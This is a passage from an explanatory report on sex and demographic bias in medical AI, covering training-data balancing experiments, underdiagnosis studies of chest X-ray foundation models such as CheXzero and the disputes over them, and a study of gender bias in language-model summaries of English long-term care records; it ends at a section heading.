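This is the same trade-off as in the invented blood marker example. Lotfinia and colleagues did not vary the share of women in training, but they pre-trained some models on racially balanced data. The typical race gap in false positives was 9.6 per 100 healthy images with balanced data and 8.9 without. They suggest that developers examine the cut-off for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test separate cut-offs.

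### Heart, liver and skin data

Balancing has had equally mixed results outside radiology. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* compares random forests trained on original records with random forests trained on sex-balanced ones. As in the liver experiment, the researchers balanced the data with interpolated records of women. One dataset was for predicting death among 299 patients with heart failure, and the other was for detecting coronary artery disease:

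| Dataset | Training data | Overall accuracy | Women's false negative rate | Men's false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Original | 84.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% |
| Heart failure | Balanced | 76.0% | 85.3% | 67.4% |
| Coronary disease | Original | 85.7% | 24.9% | 13.2% |
| Coronary disease | Balanced | 87.7% | 4.8% | 12.5% |

Balancing the coronary data removed most of the missed disease in women with no apparent harm to men, and the gap between the sexes reversed. In the heart failure data, the balanced models missed most deaths in both sexes. The researchers suggest that mixing women and men may have given the model conflicting signs of disease. But models trained on only one sex also missed between 65% and 79% of deaths, so mixing cannot fully explain the result. The datasets were small, and interpolated records contain no information about new patients.

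The effect of balancing also depends on the kind of model. In the liver data, balancing had narrowed the gap between women and men with one model and widened it with another. Straw and Wu also tried a support vector machine, which separates ill and healthy patients with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Balancing turned its gap of 2.6 percentage points against women into a gap of 4.6 points against men. Overall accuracy rose with all four kinds of model, including those where the gap grew.

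The share of women in the training data has a clearer effect with skin images. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish malignant from benign lesions, using seven mixes of patients from all male to all female. Their standard model did much worse on women when the training data were all male or 95% male, and about equally well on both sexes when the data were balanced or mostly female. When the data were all female, it did worse on men, but by a smaller margin.

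Raumanns and colleagues ran each mix only five times and did no significance tests. They also cite an earlier study that found no significant sex gap in a commercial skin cancer model trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly from men. They suspect that larger datasets make models less sensitive to imbalance, and their own training sets had only a few thousand images.

### When the groups look different to the model

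Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer an explanation for these conflicting results. They measured how a model's accuracy on a group changes with the group's share of the fine-tuning data, keeping the total amount of data fixed. They started with models already trained on a random sample of a dataset. For each attribute, such as sex or age, they built eleven fine-tuning sets, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They repeated the fine-tuning nine times for each set and fitted a straight line to the group's accuracy against its share.

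The slope of the line shows how much a group's share of the training data affects accuracy. The table gives the estimated gain in accuracy when a group's share rises from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups, with the whole network fine-tuned. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive cases the model flags and the share of negative cases it clears.

| Task | Attribute | Gain in percentage points |
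|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, MIMIC-CXR | Frontal or side view | 3.4 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| | Age under or over 60 | 0.9 |
| | Gender | 0.4 |
| | White or non-white | −0.3 |
| Malignant skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 |
| | Sex | 5.8 |
| Toxic online comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 |
| | Mentions gender | 2.3 |

Alloula and colleagues first checked whether a group benefited more from extra data if it was rare in the original training set, if the model initially performed badly on it, or if its proportion of positive cases was unusual. None of these three common explanations consistently predicted the gains across the datasets.

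They propose instead that the gain depends on how far apart the model places the two groups in its embeddings, which they call the latent separation hypothesis. If ill women and ill men have similar embeddings, a rule learned from men will also work for women. Frontal and side X-rays look very different, so a rule learned from one view may not work for the other.

To illustrate the idea, the researchers trained a small network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Some digits were red and some green, but colour was unrelated to whether a digit was odd or even, and the network gave both colours similar embeddings. Changing the share of red digits in the fine-tuning data had little effect on accuracy. Low and high digits had more distinct embeddings, because the network had to recognise their shapes, and accuracy on either group dropped sharply when that group became rare in the data.

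### A limit on how much balance can matter

Alloula and colleagues measure separation with the total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q, it is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any region S:

TV(P, Q) = maximum over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The researchers compare ill women with ill men, and healthy women with healthy men, so that a difference in disease rates does not count as separation. If neither distance is greater than ε, then for two models trained with different shares of women:

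|A₁(women) − A₂(women)| ≤ 2ε + |A₁ − A₂|

A₁ and A₂ are the models' balanced accuracies on everyone in the test data, and A₁(women) and A₂(women) are their balanced accuracies on women. The same limit applies to men.

In the proof, a classifier divides the embeddings into an "ill" region and a "healthy" region. If the embeddings of ill women and ill men differ by at most ε, then the share of ill women whose embeddings fall in the "ill" region is within ε of the share for all ill people. The same is true of healthy people and the "healthy" region. Each model's accuracy on women is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy. Since the two models' overall accuracies differ by |A₁ − A₂|, their accuracies on women differ by at most |A₁ − A₂| + 2ε.

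If ε is 0.05 and the two models' overall accuracies differ by half a percentage point, changing the share of women can change accuracy on women by at most 10.5 points. But the formula gives no useful limit when the groups are far apart. In the blood marker example, ill women had a mean of 8 and ill men a mean of 10, so the distance was 0.68. Twice that is 136 percentage points, and accuracy can't change by more than 100. In that example, moving from 90% male data to balanced data raised balanced accuracy for women from 79% to 92%.

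The theorem assumes that the embeddings stay fixed, that only the model's last layer is retrained, and that the model chooses between two labels. It also assumes that the two training sets differ only in their mix of groups and that the test data stay the same. It shows that balance cannot matter much when the groups are close together, but not that it must matter when they are far apart.

Experiments support the broader hypothesis. Separation correlated with the effect of representation whether the researchers retrained only the last layer, fine-tuned the whole network or trained from scratch. In another test on chest X-rays, they added a penalty during pre-training that pushed the embeddings of different X-ray views closer together. This reduced the measured distance by about 13% and almost eliminated the effect of changing the training mix. However, it also lowered overall accuracy from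 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty is not yet a useful remedy.

The distance between the groups is difficult to measure. An embedding may have a thousand numbers, and Alloula and colleagues compared the groups on each number separately, then averaged the results. This average can be much smaller than the distance in the theorem, because two groups can overlap on each number alone and still be easy to separate using several together.

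Jones and Glocker found that models could identify sex almost perfectly from chest X-rays. If an embedding keeps that information, the full distance between women and men is large, and the theorem gives no useful limit. The evidence that balancing by sex has little effect on these models therefore comes from the training experiments, not from the proof.

### Tests on two foundation models

Alloula and colleagues also tested two foundation models for chest X-rays, both trained on more than a million images. CheXagent was trained on images paired with text, and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 on images alone. They passed MIMIC-CXR images through each model and trained a single classification layer on 16,000 of the resulting embeddings, varying the mix of groups as before.

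Gender and age were more separated in these models than in the smaller network trained for one task, perhaps because a general-purpose model has to represent more features of an image. The imaging attributes were still the most separated, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers predicted that balancing would matter in that order, most for imaging attributes and least for gender. Balancing by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by view or scanning procedure raised average accuracy on the groups by about three percentage points in both models. The result was similar when they also adjusted some of CheXagent's internal layers.

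These results do not show that foundation models perform equally well for women and men. A model can be unaffected by the share of women in its fine-tuning data and still miss more disease in women, as work on underdiagnosis by another chest X-ray model, CheXzero, suggests. The experiments changed only the fine-tuning data, so they do not show the effect of having few images of women among the million used in pre-training.

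### When balance matters

The 2020 experiment and the newer one probably disagree partly because they changed the share of women at different stages of training. Larrazabal and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs and retrained all of it on chest X-rays, so a model given only men's X-rays had never been trained on a woman's. Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already learned from X-rays of both sexes. When they trained models from scratch, the effects of the training mix were up to about ten times as large as when they retrained only the last layer. The share of women therefore seems to matter most when a model first learns from X-rays, and less when a hospital adapts a model already trained on them.

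The balance of women and men in the training data is also more likely to matter when one sex is nearly absent, when the dataset is small, and when a model needs different rules to make the same diagnosis in women and men. The skin lesion experiments meet several of these conditions. Alloula and colleagues found somewhat larger effects when the share of women was very high or very low, and when the fine-tuning set was smaller. Their main chest X-ray results show a small effect but cover only one finding, fluid around the lungs, so the effect could be larger for another disease.

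They recommend that a hospital fine-tuning a foundation model measure separation first, then prioritize balancing the attributes with the largest distances. If women and men are close together, the hospital may gain more by collecting better data overall or a better mix of X-ray views. It would still need to check for unreliable labels, shortcuts such as chest drains, and a cut-off that suits one sex better than the other, because changing the number of women will not reliably correct any of these.

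Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse their findings to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups. Their method is also least reliable for small groups, because having few examples makes estimates of separation noisy. Broad categories can also hide differences, so a model that is insensitive to the balance of white and non-white patients may still be sensitive to the share of a particular ethnic group. The researchers recommend reporting the uncertainty, repeating the experiments and consulting medical experts before acting on the results. Even if extra images of women would not improve a model, developers need enough women in the test data to measure how often it misses their illnesses.

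## Chest X-ray foundation models and missed disease in women

Tests of CheXzero, a foundation model trained on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them, provide the most detailed evidence that such models can miss more disease in women than in men. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap comes from the model and how much from the patients and labels in the test data, and about whether the model's ability to recognise a patient's sex causes the gap.

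### How CheXzero works

In *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) trained CheXzero on 377,110 X-rays, each paired with its radiology report, from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital. They started from CLIP, which had already learned to match ordinary pictures with text. One network turns an X-ray into an embedding, and another does the same for the report's "impression", the radiologist's short summary. Training adjusted both networks on batches of 64 pairs, so that the embedding of each X-ray moved closer to that of its own report and further from those of the other 63.

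Nobody gave the model a list of diagnoses. To look for a condition such as atelectasis, the user compares the X-ray with two prompts, "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis". If s₁ is the image's similarity score with the first prompt and s₂ its score with the second, the model's probability is:

p(atelectasis) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

CheXzero gives a condition a probability of 50% when its two prompts score equally. It can look for another condition with just a new pair of prompts, provided the training reports describe that condition often enough. To get yes-or-no answers, Tiu and colleagues set a cut-off for each condition using a small set of labelled images. On 500 test images from CheXpert, CheXzero had an average AUROC of 0.889 across five conditions. Its yes-or-no answers were about as accurate overall as those of three radiologists.

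Radiology reports are human judgements, so they can be biased just as labels can. If a radiologist overlooks a faint shadow on a woman's lung and describes the image as normal, training teaches the model to associate that image with descriptions of healthy lungs. The model can therefore pick up any tendency among radiologists to miss more disease in women.

### What counts as missed disease

For a single disease, a missed case is a false negative. Many chest X-ray collections also have a "no finding" label, which applies when an image shows none of the listed diseases. A positive answer then means that the patient looks healthy, which reverses the usual meaning of the two errors:

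| | Model answers "no finding" | Model reports disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patient | False positive (missed disease) | Correct |
| Healthy patient | Correct | False negative (false alarm) |

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured underdiagnosis by the false positive rate for "no finding". They were concerned about triage, in which software decides whom a clinician sees first. A patient wrongly labelled healthy may wait longer or receive no treatment, whereas a patient given the wrong disease label still sees a clinician, who may notice the mistake.

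These consequences are likely but have not been observed. The chest X-ray studies discussed here were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran models on stored images of past patients, whose care did not depend on the models' output. The studies measured errors that could delay treatment, but not actual delays or harm to patients.

The size of a gap also depends on the cut-off. A stricter cut-off for "no finding" clears fewer ill people but causes more false alarms. Most of these studies apply one cut-off to everybody, which can create a gap by itself, as with the invented blood marker. They also choose that cut-off by different rules, so their gaps are not directly comparable.

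### Comparing CheXzero with radiologists

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero on five chest X-ray collections, three from the United States and one each from Spain and Vietnam. They calculated the underdiagnosis gap between groups for each disease, using the cut-off that gave the largest difference between the true positive rate (the share of ill people the model flags) and the false positive rate. KAD, another model trained on images and text, gave similar results.

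Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero was about as good as the radiologists or better at detecting fluid around the lungs, cloudy areas in the lungs and a widened central part of the chest, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.94. But its underdiagnosis gaps were larger than the radiologists' average gaps for all three conditions. The difference was especially large for the gap between Black women and white men.

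This is useful evidence that a model can match experts on average while its errors fall less evenly across groups than theirs do. But the estimates for Black women probably rest on very few patients. Black patients supplied about 5% of all CheXpert images, so a random sample of 666 would contain about 36 images of Black women and men, and only some would show a given disease. The paper's p-values, some as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, probably come from comparing repeated random resamples of the same images. More resampling makes such values smaller without adding any patients.

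Yang and colleagues had far more images for the "no finding" label on MIMIC-CXR. CheXzero wrongly cleared women more often than men, Black patients more often than white patients, and patients aged 18 to 40 more often than those over 80. The rate was higher still for Black women. Among women who were ill, the model cleared those aged 18 to 40 about 20 percentage points more often than those over 80. The group sizes match those of the whole collection, so this test seems to include images CheXzero had trained on. However, Yang and colleagues report consistent gaps on CheXpert, the NIH images and the Vietnamese collection, which it had not trained on.

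The researchers could test many more kinds of finding with PadChest, the Spanish collection, using 39,053 images that physicians had annotated. They selected 48 findings with more than 100 examples each and an AUROC of at least 0.7. For 31 of the 48, the false negative rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points. The largest difference was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules (several small, rounded spots in the lungs).

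The PadChest figures are less precise than they look. The 24-point gap for multiple nodules comes from only 102 examples. If half were from women, the margin of error from sampling would be roughly 12 to 19 points on either side, yet the published interval runs only from 22.5 to 26.0. A finding with about 100 examples could easily show a 5-point gap by chance, and the largest of 48 noisy estimates is likely to be too high. Yang and colleagues also give the size of these gaps without saying which sex fared worse for each finding, so the figure of 31 is not a count of conditions that CheXzero misses more often in women.

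The age results show how extreme these estimates can get. For tracheostomy tubes, which had 163 examples, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was 100 points. The model must have found every tube in one age group and none in the other, which is most likely when one group is very small.

Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a DenseNet, an ordinary model trained on disease labels, and found that neither was consistently fairer. The two had almost the same overall AUROC for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR. CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps on held-out MIMIC-CXR images, while the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections.

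### The 2021 study and its critics

Concern about underdiagnosis by chest X-ray models began with conventional neural networks. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH images separately, then on all 707,626 images together. The models wrongly labelled women as healthy more often than men in every setting except the NIH images alone, where the pattern reversed. In MIMIC-CXR, they also missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and more often in patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

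Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the reversal in the NIH data. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses that its researchers are studying, and its dataset shares fewer disease labels with the others and contains only frontal views. In the NIH data, "no finding" therefore rules out a different set of diseases in a different kind of patient.

The researchers argue that the models were selectively underdiagnosing some groups, because the groups with more missed disease usually had fewer false alarms. A model that was simply less reliable for a group should produce more of both errors. The labels came from clinical reports, in which women may already be underdiagnosed, so they suspected that the models were amplifying an existing bias.

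Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the same pattern can arise when a single cut-off is applied to groups that differ in age and disease rates. In CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% of white women over 40 but 21% of Black women under 40. These starting rates affect a model's answer if it can infer a patient's age and race from the image. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

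odds of "no finding" given the image = odds before seeing the image × strength of the evidence

Suppose two women's X-rays look fairly healthy, so that the evidence multiplies the odds of "no finding" by 5. The probability of "no finding" then rises from 7% to 27% for the older white woman and from 21% to 57% for the younger Black woman. With a cut-off of 40%, the model labels only the younger woman "no finding". Both probabilities may be well calibrated, yet if both women are ill, the model misses disease only in the younger one. More generally, members of a healthier group get fewer false alarms, but those who are ill are more likely to be overlooked.

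Label errors are harder to deal with. Suppose radiologists called 20 out of 100 ill women healthy, and the dataset recorded their mistakes as the truth. A model that copied every mistake would look perfect, while one that correctly recognised all 100 illnesses would seem to have raised 20 false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues drew their training and test images at random from the same collections, so both sets would contain the same kind of mistake. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore argue that these tests cannot separate a biased model from biased data. They add that software extracted the labels from reports, and that its accuracy score (F1) was as low as 0.76 for "no finding" when checked against radiologists. A second reply, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), also called for attention to such factors.

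Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair, and a difference in disease rates does not settle the ethical question. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had argued in the original paper that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when disease rates differ, because an ill patient is disadvantaged if the model misses her disease on the basis that she belongs to a healthier group. Their argument is strong if the software decides which patients wait.

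Their results depend heavily on the choice of measure. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill people whom the model clears. By another measure, the share of cleared people who are ill, the results tended to favour women over men and younger people over older ones. When disease rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot equalise both measures and the false alarm rate across groups at once. Using a separate cut-off for each group could equalise the underdiagnosis rate, but it might create large differences in false alarms, and the software would need to know each patient's group.

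Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested part of the criticism in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. The groups in their data differed in several ways at once. In MIMIC-CXR, for example, women supplied 60% of the images of Black patients but only 43% of those of white patients, and the Black patients were younger on average. The researchers resampled the test images to correct for differences in age, race and disease rates. This removed some of the gaps in error rates, so the critics were right that the original comparison mixed several causes. Other gaps remained after the correction, which also could not fix any wrong labels in the data.

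### Does recognising sex cause the gap?

Yang and colleagues offer another explanation for CheXzero's errors. They selected 480 MIMIC-CXR images with equal numbers from each group and trained a simple classifier to predict the patients' characteristics from the model's embeddings. The AUROC was 0.92 for sex, 0.78 for identifying Black patients and 0.83 for identifying Black women. The researchers suggest that this demographic information may cause the gaps in missed disease. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports such information in models for chest, eye and skin images and makes a similar argument.

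The comparison with radiologists weakens this explanation for sex. Three radiologists also identified sex from the X-rays fairly well, although they were close to chance on race. Different radiologists read the CheXpert images, but if experts can generally recognise sex and still have smaller gaps, recognition alone is not enough to cause a large gap. Adding the patient's characteristics to CheXzero's prompts, as in "the female patient has pneumonia", reduced the gaps for cloudy areas in the lungs and "no finding", but not for pneumonia.

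In their study of resampled test images, Glocker and colleagues explain why a model can contain information without using it. For example, an embedding could consist of two numbers whose sum indicates disease and whose difference indicates sex. A classifier could read both disease and sex perfectly, but changing only the difference would leave the disease score the same. Predicting sex from an embedding therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the disease classifier relies on it.

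In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), the same group compared a proprietary foundation model with an ordinary DenseNet on 38,240 CheXpert test images. The foundation model had been trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. For each model, they identified the few directions along which the embeddings varied most. The embeddings of women's and men's X-rays differed significantly along all four leading directions in the foundation model, but along none in the DenseNet.

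Three disease classifiers were trained on the foundation model's embeddings and tested on data balanced by race, age and disease rates. Each classifier was scored by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, using the same cut-off for all patients. For "no finding", the score for women was 6.8% to 7.8% below each classifier's average across groups. For fluid around the lungs, the score for Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below average. The ordinary model had smaller gaps and performed better overall.

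The model with stronger traces of sex also had larger performance gaps, but the comparison covered only two models, which also differed in their training data and methods. The researchers could not retrain the foundation model's internal layers because its owner provided only embeddings, whereas the DenseNet was fully trained on CheXpert. That difference could account for some of the gap. A lower score can also reflect more missed disease, more false alarms or both.

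More recent experiments have compared versions of the same model. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, kept the image model Rad-DINO fixed and trained different classifiers on top of it to detect eight labels in MIMIC-CXR. The most elaborate classifier combined information from four of the model's twelve layers. The researchers varied which layers it used and measured how well it could then identify race and sex:

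| Layers used | AUROC for Black patients | AUROC for sex | AUROC for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.880 | 0.987 | 0.839 |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0.951 | 0.999 | 0.852 |
| 2, 3, 11, 12 | 0.945 | 0.999 | 0.842 |
| 3, 6, 9, 12 | 0.946 | 0.999 | 0.855 |

The early layers encoded race most weakly but had the largest differences in accuracy between groups, the opposite of what we would expect if stronger encoding caused larger gaps. More accurate classifiers did not consistently have smaller gaps. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers should measure fairness separately for each task instead of inferring it from how strongly a model encodes an attribute.

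The experiment provides more evidence about race than about sex. Every version of the model could identify sex almost perfectly, so there was little variation in how well they encoded it to compare with the performance gaps. Gupta and colleagues also used only one dataset and measured only AUROC, not how often the models missed disease at a particular cut-off.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether disease predictions depended on sex by removing it from the embeddings. They estimated how much each number in an embedding varied with sex, subtracted that part and retrained the disease classifier. They tested six general and medical image models on ten chest findings. Classifiers could identify sex from the embeddings with an average AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUROC for disease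 by less than 0.001. Classifiers identified heart failure less accurately (0.774), but removing it lowered the AUROC for disease by 0.018.

How useful an attribute was depended mostly on how closely it was associated with the finding. Heart failure often occurs with fluid in and around the lungs, so traces of heart failure help a classifier find that fluid. Sex was only weakly associated with most of the ten findings. In CheXzero, removing race lowered the AUROC by 0.0013, while the gap between the best and worst racial groups averaged 0.059.

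These results count against the simple claim that a model misses disease in women because it can tell they are women, but they do not rule it out for CheXzero. Kim and colleagues left CheXzero out of their main analysis because it had been trained on MIMIC-CXR images. They also excluded the "no finding" label, which is central to the underdiagnosis dispute. Their method removed only linear information about sex from the embeddings. A small neural network could still identify sex from the altered embeddings with an AUROC of 0.97, so a more complex disease classifier might still use that information.

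A model's ability to recognise sex may do most harm when the labels are already wrong, as in Jones and Glocker's relabelling experiment, and might do little if radiologists' reports were equally accurate for women and men. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes testing this more directly by checking whether a model's unfairness rises and falls with how strongly it encodes sex.

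Testing whether a model uses sex is easier when the user states it in words. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 varied radiology cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. The researchers found ten significant demographic differences in accuracy, some by race and some by sex, when they gave the models basic instructions, and none when they asked the models to reason step by step. These are general-purpose models answering published teaching cases, so the result does not apply to CheXzero, which compares an image with short prompts.

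Across the nine models that Kim and colleagues examined for fairness, the gaps by age and race were 5 to 7 percentage points in AUROC but 14 to 17 points in false positive rates at a working cut-off. A hospital that checked only AUROC could therefore overlook most of a gap. To check for these gaps, hospitals would also need test images whose diagnoses do not depend solely on the original reports.

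## Summaries of long-term care records in England

Researchers can check an X-ray model's answer against a diagnosis, but a summary of someone's notes has no single right answer. Two accurate summaries of the same notes can give different impressions of how ill the person is. This matters for long-term care in England, where local councils arrange help with tasks such as washing and dressing. Councils allocate this care by need, which social workers judge partly from written records. These records often span decades and are too long for anyone to read in full, so there is a strong case for having a language model summarise them.

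In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Sam Rickman (2025), a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested whether four models summarise the same notes differently for a woman and a man. He used real records from a London council. Summaries by Google's Gemma played down women's health problems compared with men's, while those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. He did not test the tools councils use or measure the care anyone received.

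### How Rickman swapped the gender

The council's records covered 3,046 older adults and dated from 2010 to 2020. Rickman used the "pen portrait", a description of a person's needs that a social worker writes during an assessment. He kept the 2,030 portraits of at least 200 words, then removed near-duplicates and any over 500 words, which were too long for his graphics card. He also removed portraits that would describe a different situation if the person's gender changed, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy.

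Llama 3 then made the gender-swapped versions in two passes. It first copied each portrait, correcting spelling and punctuation but changing almost nothing else. It then changed the gender in the corrected copy, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "lady" became "gentleman". Without the first pass, only one version in each pair would have contained the social worker's typing errors, and those errors, rather than gender, might have caused differences in the models' output.

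To check the swaps, Rickman used software to split both versions into sentences and count the words. He discarded every pair whose sentence or word counts differed, ignoring gendered words such as "man". This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women and 256 about men. The people were 82.5 years old on average, and the council had recorded 69% of them as white British.

Llama 3 was also one of the four models tested, which is a weakness of the design because it might treat women and men more evenly when the text is partly its own wording. But Llama 3 produced both versions of every pair, and the word check left little room for changes other than gender.

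The other models were Gemma, released in 2024 like Llama 3, and two benchmark models from 2019, Meta's BART and Google's T5. Each model summarised both versions of every portrait at six maximum lengths, from 50 tokens to no limit. This produced 29,616 summaries (617 portraits × 2 versions × 4 models × 6 lengths).

### Tone, topics and words

Rickman first compared the tone of the summaries using two existing classifiers. SiEBERT labels a sentence as positive or negative, and Regard, which its developers designed to detect demographic bias, gives a score from 0 to 1. He rejected a third classifier because it scored the male and female versions of the original notes differently, before any model had summarised them. He then fitted this regression:

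sentiment = b₀ + b₁ × model + b₂ × male + b₃ × (model × male) + b₄ × length + document effect + error

"Male" is 1 for the male version and 0 for the female one. The b₃ term lets the gender gap differ between models, and the document effect accounts for some people's notes being more negative than others'.

To compare topics, Rickman made lists of words about physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective judgements (such as "dirty" or "rude"). He used Llama 3 and Gemma to pick candidate terms from the original notes, then edited the lists by hand. He counted the terms in the summaries and compared the totals with chi-squared tests, adjusting for the number of tests.

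Finally, he compared individual words with a second regression:

log(expected count) = b₀ + b₁ × male + b₂ × length + b₃ × document

In this equation, e raised to the power b₁ is the ratio of men's to women's counts. For "unable" in Gemma's summaries, b₁ was 0.30, so the word appeared about 1.35 times as often for men. Rickman concluded that a word's use differed by gender only if both this regression and an adjusted test on the overall counts showed a difference.

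| Model | Tone, women minus men (Regard) | Tone, women minus men (SiEBERT) | Physical health terms, men compared with women | Mental health terms, men compared with women | Words that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.007* | +0.042* | +4.7%* | +8.1%* | 34 |
| Llama 3 | −0.002 | −0.006 | −0.6% | −0.6% | 0 |
| BART | −0.004 | +0.009* | 0.0% | +6.0% | 21 |
| T5 | −0.005* | −0.010* | +1.3% | −3.3% | 2 |

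An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. A positive number in the tone columns means that the women's summaries were more positive, which is not necessarily good for them, because a positive summary of a frail person's notes may mention fewer problems. At the shortest length, the regression estimates Gemma's SiEBERT score at about 0.73 for women and 0.69 for men. But tone is weak evidence on its own, because the two classifiers' scores were barely correlated (0.09). As summaries got longer, Regard rated them as more positive and SiEBERT rated them as more negative.

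Gemma's summaries contained an average of 4.1 physical health terms for men and 3.9 for women, and 0.98 mental health terms for men and 0.91 for women. Gemma also used 10% more words about physical appearance for men than for women, but almost exactly the same number of subjective words for both sexes. BART used 6% more subjective words for men, which was its only significant topic difference.

These average gaps are small, and the significance tests on the totals probably overstate their certainty. The tests treat every word as independent evidence, although each model summarised the same person's notes six times.

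Gemma's choice of words differed more:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Uses for women | Uses for men |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 1 | 18 |
| Complex | 105 | 167 |
| Unable | 276 | 373 |
| Require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| Despite | 753 | 478 |
| Text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

"Complex" usually described a man's medical history, and "despite" often introduced a statement that a woman was managing well in spite of her impairments. "Text" appeared more often in women's summaries because Gemma often began them by describing the document, with a phrase such as "the text describes", but began men's summaries by describing the man. In a 50-token summary, that opening leaves less room for the woman's illnesses, which may explain some of the missing health terms, though Rickman did not test this.

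Some of the differences do not fit a simple stereotype. Gemma also used "able", "happy" and "Saturday" significantly more for men. BART's summaries contained forms of "disable" 18 times for women and never for men, the reverse of Gemma's pattern. Because each portrait was summarised six times, 18 uses could come from as few as three people's notes, so the rarest words are poor evidence of a general tendency.

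One pair of Gemma's summaries came from notes about an 84-year-old who lived alone. The man's version mentioned a complex medical history, poor mobility and the lack of a care package. The woman's version described her as independent despite her limitations and able to manage her own personal care. A reader could easily conclude that only the man needed help.

A single pair can differ by chance, so the evidence of bias in Gemma depends on the totals. The same notes and tests produced no significant gap for Llama 3, which supports that evidence. Rickman reports similar results for both models with other statistical methods and with about 400 synthetic case notes.

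### Omitted or invented conditions

If a man's summary names an illness and the woman's does not, the model may have left it out of hers or invented it in his. Rickman searched the notes and all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a condition absent from the notes, 11 for women and seven for men. The gap between Gemma's summaries for men and women therefore came mainly from omitting women's conditions or describing them vaguely. In one pair, Gemma listed a man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall but mentioned only health complications in the woman's version.

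This check covered named conditions, so it does not show whether "unable" overstated a man's limitations. No care professional judged which summary in a pair was fairer to the notes, and Rickman suggests adding such a review. Word counts can also miss rare but serious differences. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. But Rickman points out that even one added sentence about a woman's unwise decisions could influence a professional who reads it.

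The results may not apply to other records, because all the notes came from one London council and were much shorter than a full care record. Other tests have also ranked the models differently. Rickman cites Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), who found Llama 3 fairer than Gemma across a range of prompts, but also Zhang and colleagues (2024), who he says found more gender bias in Llama 3 on summaries of Wikipedia content. He did not examine any model's training data, so the study cannot explain why Gemma and Llama 3 differed.

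### From a milder summary to less care

For Gemma's wording to reduce the care a woman receives, several things would have to happen in turn:

| Step | Evidence from the study |
|---|---|
| The model mentions fewer of a woman's health problems than of an identical man's | Measured, for Gemma |
| A council uses a model with this bias | Not shown |
| A social worker relies on the summary | Inferred |
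| The social worker judges her needs to be lower than his | Inferred |
| The council gives her less care, or gives it later | Inferred |

The inferred steps are plausible. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Rickman (2025) expected summaries to be most useful to people who do not know the case, such as a manager allocating cases or a social worker taking on a new one. Those readers would be the least likely to notice a missing illness. An in-person assessment should correct some first impressions, but he thought it optimistic to expect this to remove the effect entirely.

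There is little direct evidence that differences between the summaries affect care decisions. To support the claim that the way information is presented affects decisions, Rickman cites a comparison of two electronic record displays in intensive care, a very different setting. A more direct test would randomly give social workers either the male or the female summary of the same notes and ask how much care they would recommend. Rickman's study involved no such decisions, so the size of any effect on care is unknown. A difference of 0.2 health terms per summary might change very few decisions, but calling a woman independent when she needs help could matter a great deal to her.

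### What councils actually use

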